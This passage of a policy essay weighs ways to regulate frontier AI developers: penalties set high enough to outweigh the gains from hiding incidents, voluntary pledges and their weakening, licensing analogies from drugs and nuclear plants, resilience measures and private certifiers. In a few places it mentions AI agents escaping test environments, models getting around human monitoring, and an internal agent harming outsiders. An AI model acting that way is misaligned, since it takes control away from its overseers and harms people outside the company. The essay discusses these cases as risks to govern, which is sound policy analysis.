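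Courts would enforce these rules, so there would be no need for a new agency, and a careful developer would pay only for its auditors. But the penalties would have to be large, because a company that hides an accident may never get caught. Suppose an internal agent does $20 million of damage to a stranger who doesn't know where the attack came from. If the developer owns up, it pays $20 million. If it keeps quiet and has a 10 percent chance of discovery, it expects to pay $2 million. An extra penalty *P* makes honesty the cheaper choice only when

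0.1 × ($20 million + *P*) > $20 million

so *P* has to be more than $180 million, or nine times the damage. With a 1 percent chance of discovery, it would have to be more than 99 times the damage. The US Supreme Court's limit on punitive damages would get in the way well before then, although a legislature might avoid that limit by making the extra sum a fine paid to the government.

Personal liability would reach decision-makers even if they had left the company before anyone sued. Suppose a director has $50 million and the company has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for which the director would be liable. The director's expected loss is $1 million. Few directors would refuse to remove that loss by hiring auditors with the company's money. They might prefer a lenient auditor, though, so courts would have to check carefully that auditors were independent. The legislature would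 also have to stop the company from covering its directors' losses. Some capable people might decline to serve on the board.

Ramakrishnan also suggests penalizing a developer that causes a catastrophe if it omitted a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe. This would hold every developer to the standard of the most careful one. But companies could protect themselves by agreeing, openly or not, that none of them would be the first to adopt a new precaution.

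All of these penalties still require an injury and a successful lawsuit, and Ramakrishnan himself doubts that they would be enough. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. He now thinks that dangerous abilities are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

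### Promises that nobody can enforce

Much of what developers do now is voluntary. Most frontier developers have published a safety policy describing how they will test and protect their models. METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, notes that companies may update these policies as their understanding improves, but companies may also weaken them. Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge therefore no longer applies when competition makes it hardest to keep. California's SB 53 would not have prevented this, because it also lets developers weaken their promises.

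Company policies can also leave out the period before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its main risk process to models the company has deployed externally. The process applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division signed an accord at the White House. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

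The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it in its announcement as a reason for letting in its four assessors. But thezvi points out that the announcement leaves out Altman's earlier pledge of access equal to an employee's. OpenAI committed to less under the accord than Altman pledged, so it can say it has kept its commitment to the White House even if it has not kept his pledge.

A developer that breaks a public commitment might still face legal consequences. Ramakrishnan argues that courts could use these commitments to widen developers' duty of care, perhaps to cover the financial losses that negligence law mostly excludes. Governments obtained the commitments partly to protect potential victims, and may have put off regulation because of them. He calls this an extension of existing doctrine, and no court has adopted it for AI. If one did, the accord would be an obvious commitment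 to apply it to.

Companies have also made sacrifices they never promised. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards, and it says the pause hurt it competitively. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic decided to delay pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which the company said was unrelated to any security incidents. These pauses show that a developer can slow down by choice, but the first to do so faces the greatest disadvantage, which is why both companies now ask for shared rules.

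OpenAI has most recently proposed capability limits that every developer would observe. Before a model passed a limit, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests focusing on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different developers' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

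According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could give courts and regulators a clearer idea of what careful developers do. But its founders would be writing standards for themselves, and a developer that wanted to ignore those standards could decline to join.

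### Drugs, pathogens and nuclear plants

Governments regulate dangerous work in other industries long before a sale, and even when nothing will ever be sold. An American drug company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it first tests a new drug on people. A laboratory that holds the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, which screens the staff and inspects the premises. A nuclear plant needs a licence before it starts up. These laws apply because of what an organisation has or does, so a lack of customers is no reason to exempt AI developers.

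The laboratory rules carry over best to stored weights. A rule could require background checks for anyone who can copy a dangerous model, a record of who has access, and immediate reporting of any theft. A regulator could enforce these requirements without understanding how the model works.

Copying is harder to deal with because a thief who copies weights leaves the original file in place, whereas an inspector at a nuclear plant can count the fuel and notice if some is missing. Bacteria can multiply too, but someone still has to carry a sample out of the building and grow it. Regulators would therefore have to rely on access records and network monitoring. Large data centres are easier to find than files, so the computing for a training run is easier to supervise than the model it produces.

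Drug approval works partly because a company usually earns little from a drug until the regulator approves it. The company pays for trials, hands over the results and waits because it wants the sales. An AI developer can profit from an unreleased model from the first day by using it to write code. If an agency controlled only release, the developer could benefit from internal use while it waited, or decide not to sell the model and keep it for itself. Requiring approval before internal use would restore some of the agency's bargaining power.

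Drug regulators also examine a product that stays the same, since the pill on sale contains the molecule the company tested. An internal model may change every day, so a developer's approval could be out of date within weeks. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, while OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

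AI training and internal deployment change so quickly that stationing inspectors on site, as nuclear plants and large banks do, would suit them better than a single approval. Such inspectors see the operation while it is running and can ask questions when something changes. METR's role inside Anthropic is similar, but it lacks the inspectors' legal authority. Inspectors at plants and banks also have agreed measurements, such as radiation levels or a bank's capital, while nobody has a comparable measure of how likely an AI model is to escape its developer's control.

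### Four objections to rules made in advance

Regulators know less about AI than the companies they would regulate. Amodei acknowledges this problem, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that officials often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He says Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that detailed rules would probably miss the most important risks, so it supported transparency laws first. It now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules.

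The objection is a good reason not to let officials specify how to train a model, but a weaker reason to keep them uninformed. A rule that gives inspectors access to incident records would narrow the gap between what officials and developers know. Developers also misjudge their own models. Anthropic, for example, revised its first explanation of its test incidents. Ramakrishnan argues that learning more about the risks may be the most urgent task.

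Approval could also entrench large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with $40 billion in annual revenue and 4 percent at one with $500 million. Lehane wants rules to cover only the few well-funded developers of the most capable systems, partly to avoid this. Exemptions may not spare small companies entirely, since Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds free them from heavier burdens. A threshold based on computing spending, like the one New York dropped, would exempt most small companies but not a rich company that sells nothing.

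Another worry is that lawmakers will fix rules too early. Ball points out that some thresholds were written before developers began to rely on large-scale reinforcement learning, so they did not cover new models that were plainly at the frontier. He put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 percent a year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today could take a quarter of that or less next year, which would put it below the American threshold without making it any less dangerous. OpenAI's perplexity measure has a similar weakness. Regulating whole companies, as Ball prefers, avoids the need to define a dangerous model. A general duty to investigate risks would also stay useful longer than a list of required tests.

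Finally, developers might move their work abroad. A country with a large market can discourage this by barring companies from selling there unless they trained their models safely, but that threat would not deter a company with no plans to sell. A rule about training would be harder to escape than one about internal use, because large data centres are slow to build elsewhere, while a company could send a model's weights overseas in an afternoon. Lehane argues for compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop. Without them, a strict national licence could push the riskiest internal work to the countries with the weakest rules.

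### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into preparing society for accidents and attacks than into restricting who can build capable models. They argue that restrictions are hard to enforce as the technology spreads, and that confining it to a few companies makes everyone dependent on those companies' systems. A fault in one system could then affect many people at once. They prefer defences that work regardless of which model an attacker uses.

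One such defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI has endorsed a Californian bill, AB 1864, that would require gene synthesis companies to do this. Screening would help whether the attacker used a stolen model, a free one or a textbook. Unlike liability, it works even if the victims could never have proved where the attacker got help.

Resilience lowers *H*, the harm to outsiders, but does not raise *s*, the share of that harm the developer bears. Suppose a $10 million precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm, and better defences reduce that figure to $20 million. The precaution is still worth taking for society as a whole, but a company that bears 2 percent of the harm has even less reason to take it. Hospitals, governments and software users also pay for most of the defences, although they did not choose to create the risk.

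A hospital cannot easily defend itself against hacking abilities that exist only in a model it has never heard of. Resilience therefore depends on some disclosure before release, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's support for transparency rules. Resilience also helps little against a hidden flaw that one model passes to the next, because outsiders would not know which weakness to prepare for.

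### Private regulators

Ball agrees that a central government agency would adapt too slowly. The private certifiers in his voluntary scheme would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He also briefly mentions that a private regulator could pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly. A company that discovered how agents escaped from its test environment could then warn its rivals through the regulator before the same thing happened to them.

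Competition might make these private certifiers faster and more expert than a government agency, but developers could also shop for a lenient one, as companies could for an undemanding cyber insurer. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this race to the bottom and relies on the government to oversee the certifiers. The government would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad certifier, so the plan only partly solves the problem of regulators who know too little.

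Developers that keep their best models to themselves gain little from joining Ball's scheme, but Amodei's proposal suggests a way to include them. It would make testing compulsory but let private organisations do it. If the same arrangement covered training and internal use, a developer would need an authorised inspector but could choose which one.
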